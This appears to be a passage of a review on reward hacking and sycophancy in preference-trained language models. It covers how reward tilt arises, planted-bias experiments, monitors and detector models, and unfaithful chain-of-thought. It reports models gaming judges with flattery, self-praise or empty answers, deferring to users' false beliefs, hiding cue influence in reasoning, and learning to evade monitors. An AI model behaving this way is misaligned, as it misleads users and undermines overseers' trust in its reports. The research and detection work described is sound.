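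This case is invented but plausible. In Sharma and colleagues' misconception experiment, the best of 4,096 sycophantic responses sometimes outscored a well-explained correction. An investigator should therefore compare average weights at the intended $\beta$ as well as average scores, and read the highest-scoring agreeing responses. Sample size limits both checks. If 1% of agreeing responses are of a certain type, a sample of 64 will miss that type more than half the time.

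### Tracing the tilt to the comparisons

A reward model learns its tilt from raters' choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the relevant choices are mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Comparing two agreeing responses can't show whether raters prefer agreement to correction. Shapira and colleagues summarise the mixed pairs by the average score difference that would explain the raters' choices:

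$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right].$$

Here $y_1$ is an agreeing response, $y_0$ is a correction, and the average covers all such pairs, weighted by how often the starting model writes each response. For example, a pair in which raters choose $y_1$ 73% of the time contributes about 1. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly and the reward model has unlimited data, $B(x)$ equals the reward tilt.

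Even if raters choose the agreeing response more than half the time, the tilt may not be positive, because it is an average of log-odds. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses are plausible and beat any correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs. But the log-odds are +0.41 for each plausible response and −4.60 for each absurd one, so the average, $B$, is about −0.09. The reward model has to give a very low score to a response that almost always loses, and those low scores pull down the average for agreement.

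However, a negative average does little to prevent amplification here, because training quickly drops the absurd responses and keeps the plausible ones, which still score 0.41 above the corrections. Agreement falls only while $\beta$ stays below about 0.1. At $\beta=2$ it rises from 20% to 34%. The majority preference was the wrong test of the average tilt, but in this case it predicted the effect of strong training better than the average did.

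Real preferences also don't fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Shapira and colleagues show that the tilt is still positive if $B$ exceeds a margin that depends on the size of the misfit. If all probabilities on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted model is wrong by 2 percentage points on average, the margin is 0.22, which corresponds to a steady 56% preference for agreement. With a weaker preference, the tilt may not be positive. In one constructed case, $B$ is 0.32 but the fitted reward has a tilt of −0.07.

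Estimating $B$ also requires several votes on each pair, because a single vote doesn't show whether the raters' preference was mild or overwhelming. If the reward model is available, measuring its tilt directly is easier and safer. The comparison data are more useful for finding where the tilt came from.

The theory also explains why a dataset with equal numbers of users on both sides of a political issue can still teach sycophancy. $B$ measures a preference for agreement with whatever the user has said, so it can be positive for both groups. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this preference is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, since a rater with a misconception will then often be judging a response to it. Chatbot Arena voters rate answers to their own prompts, and they did favour agreement with invalid moral claims. But they also differ from other raters in many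 other ways, so a proper test would need the people who wrote the prompts and strangers to rate the same responses.

### Measuring tilt and testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues measured reward tilt on factual questions, mostly from the TruthfulQA and TriviaQA benchmarks. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer but said they were unsure. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers sampled 64 responses with the model instructed to support the user's stance and 64 with it instructed to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

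The average agreeing response outscored the average correction on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On most prompts, then, the average correction scored higher. The 30% to 40% share is not enough to predict whether training will raise sycophancy overall, because that depends on how large the gap between the two average scores is and how often the starting model agrees on each prompt.

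The measurement has other weaknesses. The instructions for writing responses that agreed with the user ruled out any hint that the user might be wrong, so these responses may have sounded more assertive or encouraging than the corrections. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have scored this style higher, and they didn't control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also lacked a clear false belief. In one, the user asked for the assistant's favourite colour and suggested blue.

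Responses written under such instructions may also differ from those the starting model would write without them, which are the ones the theory describes. An investigator with enough computing power should sample without special instructions and sort the responses afterwards, which also gives the starting rate of agreement. If agreement is too rare to sample this way, instructed responses are a reasonable substitute, as long as the investigator checks for differences in style.

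To test whether tilt predicts drift, the researchers split the prompts by the sign of their tilt and applied best-of-N to a different model, a version of Llama 3 8B trained only to imitate example answers. As N grew, agreement rose on the positive-tilt prompts and fell on the others. This shows that a tilt measured on one model's responses can carry over to another's. The experiment is a weak test of anything beyond that, because the same reward model measured the tilt and chose the best-of-N responses.

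Shapira and colleagues also report that a public version of this Llama model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. This agrees with the theory, but the result comes from one checkpoint, and its developers may not have trained it with the reward models in the experiment.

Training runs with a known reward are more informative. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared training on rubrics that stressed a value with training on rubrics that played it down. The gap in unwarranted agreement grew from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, which is the expected pattern if more optimisation amplifies a constant bias. By the end, the gap was positive for all 20 values. The rate of unwarranted agreement was 37.9% with a neutral rubric, 39.9% with rubrics that stressed a value and 36.9% with rubrics that played it down, so most of the agreement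 did not depend on the choice of rubric.

### How much agreement comes from preference training

The theory describes how a model changes from its starting point but doesn't explain the starting point. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, using three benchmarks. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training, the later stage. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

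A sycophantic finished model is therefore poor evidence of a biased reward unless someone has also tested the starting model. Raters' biases could still have contributed to the results, because much of the example data was written by other language models that had themselves gone through preference training.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in one of the same models, OLMo 3, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked the model questions it could answer correctly, then told it in various ways that it was wrong. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Yang and colleagues measured a rise of only 3.3 points at the same stage with a similar test.

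The two tests began from very different rates, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Yang and colleagues used up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, and OLMo 3 already gave in 60.5% of the time before preference training. Blank and colleagues found an even higher starting rate when the user named a specific wrong answer. The model gave in 97.5% of the time before preference training and 96.7% after it. That rate had so little room to rise that even a strong bias toward agreement would hardly have shown up. Investigators should therefore choose test prompts on which the starting model sometimes agrees and sometimes doesn't.

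OLMo 3's preference data are a greater challenge to the theory. The model learned from them through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Anyone who had checked these pairs would have predicted that training would make the model less sycophantic.

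Blank and colleagues trace the increase to the models that wrote the responses. In half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred response and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. Under the same kind of pressure, the large model gave in 13.6% of the time and the tiny one 0.6%. When they swapped the two roles in that half and trained on it alone, the resulting model gave in 0.6% of the time. OLMo 3 seems to have learned to resemble the large model in general, including in how it responds to pressure, although almost none of the training conversations contained such pressure.

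This case exposes a gap in the theory, although it doesn't involve rater bias, since the larger model's response was always the preferred one. The theory assigns the best possible reward to each prompt separately, so comparisons on one prompt have no effect on another, but real models generalise across prompts. For example, rewarding agreement with users who are right could also teach a model to agree with users who are wrong. An investigator should therefore measure tilt on the kind of prompt that causes concern, even if the training data look harmless.

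### What exact optimisation leaves out

The formulas also assume that training reaches the optimal policy, but not all common algorithms are designed to reach it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and its variants as a standard part of training. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and converts each score into its distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the policies GRPO converges to differ fundamentally from the exponential reweighting.

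GRPO's conversion of scores into training signals makes the absolute size of a tilt less important. Suppose 4 of 16 responses agree with the user, the other 12 correct the user, and nothing else affects the scores. Each agreeing response then gets a training signal of about +1.7 and each correction about −0.6, whether agreement scores 0.5 points higher or 0.05. If the responses also differ in quality, the same tilt has less effect on the training signal. Under GRPO, an investigator should therefore compare the tilt with the usual spread of scores among responses to the same prompt.

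Some developers leave out the KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the objective then doesn't include the starting model. The policy that maximizes it would write only top-scoring responses, however rare they were at first. The starting model still determines which responses training samples early on, but the formulas can't predict how far the policy will move, because that depends on the algorithm and on when the developers stop training.

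## How to notice exploitation while a model is being trained

The average proxy reward almost always rises during a training run, because the training algorithm optimises it. Better answers and more flattery can produce the same rise, so developers need a second measurement that training doesn't optimise.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made such a measurement by letting a large reward model stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models. They then optimised versions of GPT-3 against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-N, the large model's score followed

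$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted for each reward model. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance.

Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve but used far more KL divergence for the same gain, so a KL value that signals trouble under one method may be harmless under another. Adding a KL penalty had roughly the same effect as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports that later work found the same rise and fall in methods that don't use a separate reward model.

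The large reward model has its own biases, so its score may peak at a different point from quality as people judge it. Developers training a real product also don't have a "gold standard" to plot.

### A bias planted on purpose

Wang and colleagues, who describe a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, built a training environment called CHERRL in which part of the bias is known. One LLM judge grades each response against a rubric, which gives a clean score between 0 and 1. A second judge looks only for a planted feature and sets $b$ to 1 if it finds it and 0 if it doesn't. The policy trains on

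$$\text{biased score}=\text{clean score}+0.5\,b,$$

and the researchers record both parts. To check the clean score, two of them graded responses from 24 evaluation steps by hand. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

The researchers used GRPO to train the policy, a small open model called Qwen3-4B. The larger Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. One task was to follow detailed instructions from the VerInstruct dataset, and the other was to answer medical questions from HealthBench. On each task the researchers planted four biases, each in a separate run: towards particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise and a fixed response structure.

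Wang and colleagues define the onset of reward hacking with two measurements. The score gap $G(t)$ is the average difference between the biased and clean scores at training step $t$. The shortcut share $M(t)$ is the percentage of high-scoring outputs, those with a biased score of at least 0.99, that contain the planted feature. After smoothing both over five steps, they take the first step at which both reach their thresholds:

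$$t_{\text{onset}}=\min\{t: G(t)\ge\Delta \text{ and } M(t)\ge m\}.$$

They repeat this for 12 combinations of thresholds, with $\Delta$ from 0.08 to 0.12 and $m$ from 15% to 30%. They report the most frequent onset, along with the range from the earliest to the latest.

The bonus is always 0.5 or nothing, so a gap of 0.10 means about one output in five already receives it. Onset in this sense is when a shortcut has become established, and the first examples appear earlier. High-scoring outputs are a good place to look for those examples, because an output with the planted feature needs a clean score of only 0.49 to enter this group, while one without it needs 0.99.

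The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs:

| Task | Planted bias | Onset (range) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed structure | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Warm closings | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
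| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |

The policy didn't start using warm closings on VerInstruct or the fixed structure on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features are too rare in such responses for the policy to have discovered them in time. This fits the rule that training can only reinforce what the policy sometimes writes.

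The last column shows the loss of skill. For the VerInstruct runs, it gives results on IFBench, a separate test of instruction following. The starting model scored 31.7, and training on the clean score alone raised this to 33.3, but all three biased runs ended below 31.7. On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8 and clean training raised this to 47.4. The runs with planted words and warm closings ended slightly above the starting model, so a developer who compared only the first and last checkpoints would have seen an improvement and missed that most of the possible gain was lost.

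A general benchmark would have been even less useful for detecting the exploitation. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers, the VerInstruct model that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, the starting model 10.3, and the cleanly trained model 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the self-praise may have raised the model's score with that judge too.

### Why some biases surface earlier

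The odds ratio in the table measures whether a shortcut tends to appear in good work. Wang and colleagues calculated it from the first 60 steps, counting a response as successful if its clean score was above 0.5. These invented counts show the calculation for 1,000 responses:

| | With shortcut | Without shortcut | Odds of shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 40 | 360 | 0.11 |
| Unsuccessful | 100 | 500 | 0.20 |

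The odds ratio is 0.11/0.20, or about 0.56, so the shortcut is less common in good responses. The bonus therefore has to overcome a disadvantage in the clean score, and exploitation should start later than it would with a ratio above 1, where the clean score already favours responses containing the shortcut and the bonus adds to that advantage.

Within each task, the onsets follow this pattern exactly, but there are only three runs per task. The ratio also varies with the number of steps used to calculate it. For the fixed structure on VerInstruct, it was 0.86 over the first 60 steps and 1.01 over the first 30. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 also made the onset earlier, moving it from step 133 to step 70 for the planted words on HealthBench and from step 316 to step 262 for the fixed structure on VerInstruct.

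The second finding is that use of the shortcut usually rises quickly after onset. In five of the six runs, it rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the fixed structure, whose share took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. The planted words on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard each feature is to produce. When they asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the fixed structure 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one difficult feature in one run.

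An odds ratio leaves out how common a shortcut is to begin with. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, put that rate at the centre of their prediction. They studied maths problems where an LLM judge sometimes accepts an empty answer, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". Their predictor, called exposure, is the expected number of rewarded uses of a pattern per training step:

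$$\text{exposure}=N\times P(\text{policy writes the pattern})\times P(\text{judge accepts it}).$$

A pattern's exposure is the expected number of responses per step that contain it and fool the judge. With $N$ = 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern most likely to fool the judge when it appeared took hold first in only six.

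The researchers had to plant these patterns in the policy's fine-tuning data, because the original model almost never wrote them (19 times in about 175,000 responses). They also tested only one small policy. Still, exposure is easy to measure, and developers can use it to rank the patterns to count from the first training step. They should keep counting after one pattern appears, because in six of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a second pattern took hold later, and the judge accepted it more often than the first.

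Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts. Under GRPO, an exploit that the rater accepts scores well above average when most honest attempts at the same prompt fail, so it receives about 2.6 times the training signal it would get on an easy prompt. The hard and easy problems came from different sources, which may explain part of the difference in exploitation. Plotting scores separately for hard prompts is easy and may reveal a problem sooner.

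None of these onset figures should be used to predict when exploitation will start in another training run. Lyu and colleagues define onset differently, as a rise of 5 percentage points in wrong but accepted answers at two evaluations in a row, so their step numbers aren't comparable with CHERRL's. For coding tasks, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that onset varies substantially even between repeated runs of the same training recipe, and it predicts a distribution of onset steps instead of a single step.

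### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a language model could find the onset of exploitation without seeing the clean score. Their detection agent receives the prompts, responses, step numbers, rubrics and overall scores. It compares early and late responses, guesses what shortcut the model is using, counts how often that shortcut appears at various steps, and narrows down when it spread. They compared the agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on four different models, and with a fixed monitor that judged three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

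| Detector | Total error over six runs | Total distance outside the onset ranges | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 steps | 11 steps | 0 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 (three runs) | 172 (three runs) | 3 |
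| Fixed monitor with scores | 300 (three runs) | 255 (three runs) | 3 |

The best agent was off by 20 steps on average and cost about five cents per run. Its largest error, 82 steps, came in the run with the fixed structure, where the shortcut spread so gradually that the prediction still fell within the onset range. Claude Code with Haiku placed one onset 302 steps too early after mistaking longer responses for the shortcut. The fixed monitor checked each step in isolation, but a closing line that seems harmless in one response becomes suspicious only when it appears in most of them.

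The test doesn't establish a false-alarm rate. The policy exploited the planted bias in all six of its runs, so an agent that always reported something would have looked just as good. Wang and colleagues designed the agent to finish without an alert if none of its suspicions hold up, but they didn't report whether it does so on the two runs without exploitation.

The agent also worked from complete logs, in which the late responses made the shortcut obvious. During a live run it would have to recognise the shortcut before it became common, which is harder. The agent also sometimes got the date right but the explanation wrong. When the shortcut was warm closings on HealthBench, one version of the agent identified it as padding with commentary and the other as wordiness, so someone still has to read the responses before deciding what to fix.

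### Monitors that read the reward model's activations

When the rater is a reward model whose internals are accessible, developers can monitor its activations as well as its scores. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train two models against each other. The hacker learns to write responses that score highly and escape detection. The auditor, a small classifier, uses activations from the reward model's last internal layer to estimate whether a response got its score by exploiting the reward model.

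A high score alone isn't enough to identify the examples of exploitation that the auditor is trained on. Beigi and colleagues therefore also look at where a response lies in the reward model's activations. For each prompt, the preference data contain a preferred and a rejected response, and the direction from the rejected to the preferred one represents improvement. A response from the hacker counts as a strong example of exploitation if it outscores the preferred response but lies in a different direction.

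One test of the auditor used 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all with high reward scores. The average reward was 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits, so the score was useless for telling them apart. The auditor gave the genuine responses an average of 0.89 and the exploits 0.21. GPT-4, reading only the text, gave them 0.78 and 0.34 respectively. The genuine examples came from the preference dataset, so the auditor may partly have learned to recognise who wrote a response. In a real training run, the policy writes every response.

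Beigi and colleagues report error rates between 4.4% and 8.6%, depending on the kind of exploit and error. They also report an average AUC of 0.82, meaning the auditor rates a random genuine response above a random exploit 82% of the time. The reported error rates would imply an AUC of at least 0.85, so the two results must come from different sets of responses, and the AUC is safer to rely on.

Even with the better figures, a single flag would be unreliable early in training. If 1% of responses are exploits and the auditor wrongly flags 7% of the rest, nearly nine in ten flags are false. A rise in the rate of flags is more informative, if developers have measured the rate on the starting model.

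Auditors are also less reliable on unfamiliar exploits. An auditor trained on sycophancy still worked fairly well on length, and vice versa, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77 (0.5 is chance). When an auditor was trained on either of these and tested on cheating on code, or the reverse, the AUC fell to 0.55–0.62.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, detect exploitation without needing examples of it. Their method extends InfoRM, a reward model trained to keep only the information in a response that helps predict raters' choices. They record where the starting model's responses lie in this compressed representation, then measure how far each new response is from them, adjusting for how much the starting model's responses vary. If the starting model's responses follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 1% of them will be outliers at a significance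 level of 0.01. A high share of outliers among responses from the model being trained warns of possible exploitation, and Miao and colleagues propose using this share to decide when to stop training.

An outlier is an unusual response, which could also mean an unusually good one. Miao and colleagues found that ordinary responses stayed close to the starting distribution while exploits moved away, but they used GPT-4 to label the exploits, so they may have missed those that rely on biases GPT-4 shares. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that this kind of compression can't guarantee the removal of a bias, because it doesn't target any particular bias. If raters like flattery, flattery helps predict their choices, so the compressed representation will keep it. A policy that just flatters more often than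 before might therefore never produce outliers.

Beigi and colleagues also use their auditor to reduce the rewards of suspicious responses. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* warns that training against a monitor can teach a policy to evade it. Developers who use one monitor in the reward therefore need another that does not affect the reward.

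### What to do without a clean score

Most teams have no planted bias, and many can't access their rater's activations, but they can still grade the policy's responses with a judge that plays no part in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps on prompts unlike those used in training. It grades each response with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, then measures the gap between their scores and the share of rubric criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge marks as unmet.

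Two judges will disagree somewhat before training starts, so the change in the gap between them since step 0 matters more than its size. Wang and colleagues' clean judge differed from human graders by about 0.1, which is as large as the gap that marks onset in CHERRL. Averaging over many responses would, however, shrink the random part of that difference.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three judges from different model families to reduce dependence on any one of them. It also has judges compare responses without the rubric. These judges preferred the starting model, while judges with the rubric preferred the trained one. Better grading couldn't fix this disagreement, because the rubric had left out things that mattered. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated graders, the disagreement occurred on 78.4% of prompts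 even when a strong judge had supplied the training rewards.

A held-out judge can also fail to detect exploitation. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write responses that fooled the held-out judge too, winning 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. If the held-out score rises along with the training score, the policy may have improved, or the judges may share a bias.

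People should therefore read some of the responses. If 5% of responses contain a shortcut, a random sample of 60 will include at least one of them 95% of the time. Readers should see early and late responses mixed, without step numbers or scores, as five of the CHERRL researchers did when they labelled 120 responses for signs of a shortcut. They agreed closely, but they knew which shortcut to look for. In an ordinary run, it makes sense to add responses on which the judges disagree, and to include questions with known answers so that readers don't miss persuasive mistakes.

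Without using a judge, developers can track how often responses contain features such as bold text, apologies, praise for the user and agreement with false claims, as well as how long responses are, both across all responses and among the highest-scoring ones. Comparing word frequencies at early and late training steps can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to list. However, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls pursuing one feature after another an unsustainable game of "whack-a-mole". A feature can also become common because it improves responses. Developers can check for this directly with counterfactual pairs, which compare current responses with and without the feature. If removing the feature lowers the training rater's score, but held-out judges and human readers don't find the response worse, the policy is probably earning reward for the feature itself.

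Noticing exploitation during training depends on what the team has saved. The log should contain full prompts and responses, with the step number and the score from each reward signal and rubric criterion, because the total can stay stable while one component rises and another falls. The team should also save regular checkpoints. An investigator who suspects a shortcut can then count how often it appears at widely spaced steps, find the interval where it becomes more common, and read responses from that interval closely. Wang and colleagues ask for three pieces of evidence before anyone says when a shortcut began: a period when it was rare, a clear rise, and later responses in which it still earns a high score.

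## How to detect exploitation in single responses, written reasoning and activations

A single response rarely shows whether a bias shaped it. If a user suggests a wrong date and the model repeats it, the suggestion may have caused the error, or the model might have given the same date anyway. An investigator can often tell which by changing the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes. An investigator who can't run the model again has to rely on the saved transcript, any reasoning the model wrote before answering, and its internal activations.

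### Changing only the user's view

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) asked models the same questions with and without a cue, such as the user's opinion, an appeal to an authority or a leaked answer key. One set of cues changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on 35% of general-knowledge questions, and a second set changed 16%. Every question had two options, so a changed answer moved either towards the cue or away from it. With four options, a model could also switch between two answers that the cue didn't mention.

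An investigator should score both agreement with the user and correctness. In this invented example, four models answer 100 two-option questions twice, once when the user suggests the right answer and once when the user suggests the wrong one:

| Model | Correct when user is right | Correct when user is wrong | Average correctness | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and independent | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
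| Accurate but deferential | 95% | 45% | 70% | 75% |
| Less accurate, independent | 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Accurate but contrarian | 65% | 85% | 75% | 40% |

Average correctness alone does not reveal deference, because the deferential model and the less accurate independent model have the same score. Average agreement is the same for both independent models, even though one makes more mistakes. An investigator who tested only wrong suggestions would rank the contrarian model first, because it contradicts everybody.

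Models can also answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so running the unchanged prompt twice shows how often answers change by chance alone. For open-ended answers, one judge can grade agreement with the user while another grades correctness without seeing the user's view, so the second judge can't reward an answer for siding with the user.

The same design can vary the supposed grader, for instance by stating in one prompt that the grader rewards short answers and in the other that it rewards long ones. These pairs are harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues warn that a capable model may recognise the stated preference as a test. In one of their hand-picked transcripts, a model chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that choice. It would have looked indifferent to the grader's stated preference even though it was acting on its own guess about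 what graders reward. A model that does follow the stated preference may have read it as part of its instructions.

### Language models as detectors

If only transcripts are available, the cheapest detector is another language model. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines parts of eleven public datasets into a benchmark of 92,761 entries and sorts the behaviour into six categories: gaming the style of an output, sycophancy, gaming an evaluation, exploiting the software environment, tampering with the reward, and deception. The labels come from the original datasets, so their quality varies. People reviewed some, while language models or fixed rules supplied others.

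The researchers tested six inexpensive models as detectors on 5,021 open-ended responses from six of the datasets. Each detector read a transcript and estimated the probability of reward hacking, and an estimate of 50% or more counted as a flag. About half the responses were exploits. The table's figure for the share of exploits caught is calculated from that proportion and the other published figures.

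| Detector | AUC | Accuracy | Exploits caught | Clean responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 93.1% | about 90% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 93.4% | about 89% | 2.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (five datasets) | 0.960 | 91.7% | about 93% | 9.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 89.9% | about 86% | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 86.1% | about 79% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 75.3% | about 85% | 35.3% |

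Four of the detectors (both Llama models, Qwen and Gemini) were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long tasks with tools than on the rest. The share of exploits they caught was also 25 to 28 points lower there. Those two datasets also differ from the rest in length, subject and labelling, so it is unclear what made them harder.

None of these scores covers sycophancy, which appears only in the benchmark's multiple-choice part. Each sycophancy item there pairs an answer that matches the user's view with one that doesn't, and the matching answer counts as the exploit. The label records only agreement, which is half of what a paired-prompt test measures. The other categories often leave traces in a transcript, such as a rewritten test file, but deferential agreement can look the same as honest agreement.

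A detector trained on one part of the benchmark did no better than chance on the other. Before training, Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, had an AUC of 0.587 on the multiple-choice part, which mixes sycophancy with other categories. Training it on open-ended examples lowered this AUC to 0.445. Training it on multiple-choice examples raised the AUC to 0.999 but left the model at chance on open-ended responses.

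In the open-ended part, the style category is the closest to rater bias, and the same four detectors classified 91% to 95% of its examples correctly. They would probably do worse in an investigation, because many of the examples come from a dataset whose prompts include the flawed metric, such as scoring a recommendation letter partly on its number of positive words. An investigator usually has to discover the bias without that information.

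Quan and colleagues also varied which parts of the transcripts the detectors could read. Removing the written reasoning raised Qwen3.5-4B's AUC from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's from 0.977 to 0.950. When the detectors read only the reasoning, both AUCs fell to about 0.65, so most of the evidence was in the monitored models' actions.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes reveals exploitation. Højmark and colleagues recount that early training snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote guesses about what a grader would check and tailored their output to them.

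Reasoning that never mentions a grader is much weaker evidence that a model isn't exploiting one. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints from o3's training run reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so at least 7% of transcripts must contain these actions without any reasoning about the grader. The true share could be much higher, because a model can also reason about the grader without acting on that reasoning.

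Models seem to be even less open about cues from users. Hase and Potts gave a second language model, the monitor, a question with its cue, along with the first model's reasoning and answer. The monitor then predicted what the first model would have answered without the cue. On a set of logic problems, the monitor identified only 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed gpt-oss-120b's answer. That figure covers six kinds of cue, so it doesn't measure sycophancy alone.

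Searching the reasoning for mentions of the user's opinion isn't enough, because a model can mention the opinion without acknowledging that it influenced the answer. In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a user had eaten the last donut after their husband said he was saving it. The user asked whether this was morally unacceptable and said they thought it wasn't. The model noted this opinion, then argued that taking the donut was minor and answered no, as if it had reached the verdict independently. Without the user's opinion in the prompt, it answered yes.

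*Lie to Me* (2026) therefore uses a stricter rule. Its judges count a hint as acknowledged only if the reasoning depends on it, so mentioning a hint only to dismiss or check it doesn't count. The donut transcript would probably fail this test, although it would pass a keyword search.

*Thought Branches* (2025) notes that hints shift answers even when the written reasoning never mentions them. It suggests that a hint may also work through many small changes that gradually bias the reasoning, and proposes resampling the reasoning from different points to find where the answer starts to shift.

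*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to an argument that then determines its answer. This is a fair objection to calling every omission dishonest. But an investigator looking for deference still needs to know whether the model would have answered differently without the hint, which the reasoning doesn't show.

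### Training models to admit an influence

Hase and Potts trained models to make their reasoning more informative. When the monitor mispredicted what the model would answer without the cue, the model rewrote its reasoning to state how the cue had affected it. It had up to ten attempts to write a version that let the monitor predict correctly. The researchers then trained the model towards the successful versions and away from the misleading ones, and repeated the process for up to six rounds.

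On the logic problems, the monitor's detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The low false-alarm rate matters because a model that always attributed its answer to the user's opinion would also have a high detection rate. In the donut case, the trained model's reasoning began with arguments that the act was wrong, followed by "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The model still answered no. The training rewards the model for admitting that it defers to the user but does not discourage it from deferring.

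Prompting models to be candid worked less well than training them. With the best prompt, which described the monitor's test to the model, Qwen3-235B scored 25 points below its trained version on a combined measure of detection and false alarms. Allowing gpt-oss-120b to reason for longer barely helped.

The improvement carried over to cues the models hadn't seen in training, but barely to cues against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. On the combined measure, training raised Qwen3-235B's score from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. This could matter for rater bias, since a model may have learned to avoid something raters dislike, such as hedging. The cues were also artificial and easy to define, while a preference absorbed from thousands of ratings may not be traceable to any single sentence in the prompt.

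Training that penalises a model for what its reasoning reveals can make the reasoning less informative. Reasoning can also become harder to use without such a penalty. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's reasoning as denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon.

### Detecting sycophancy in activations

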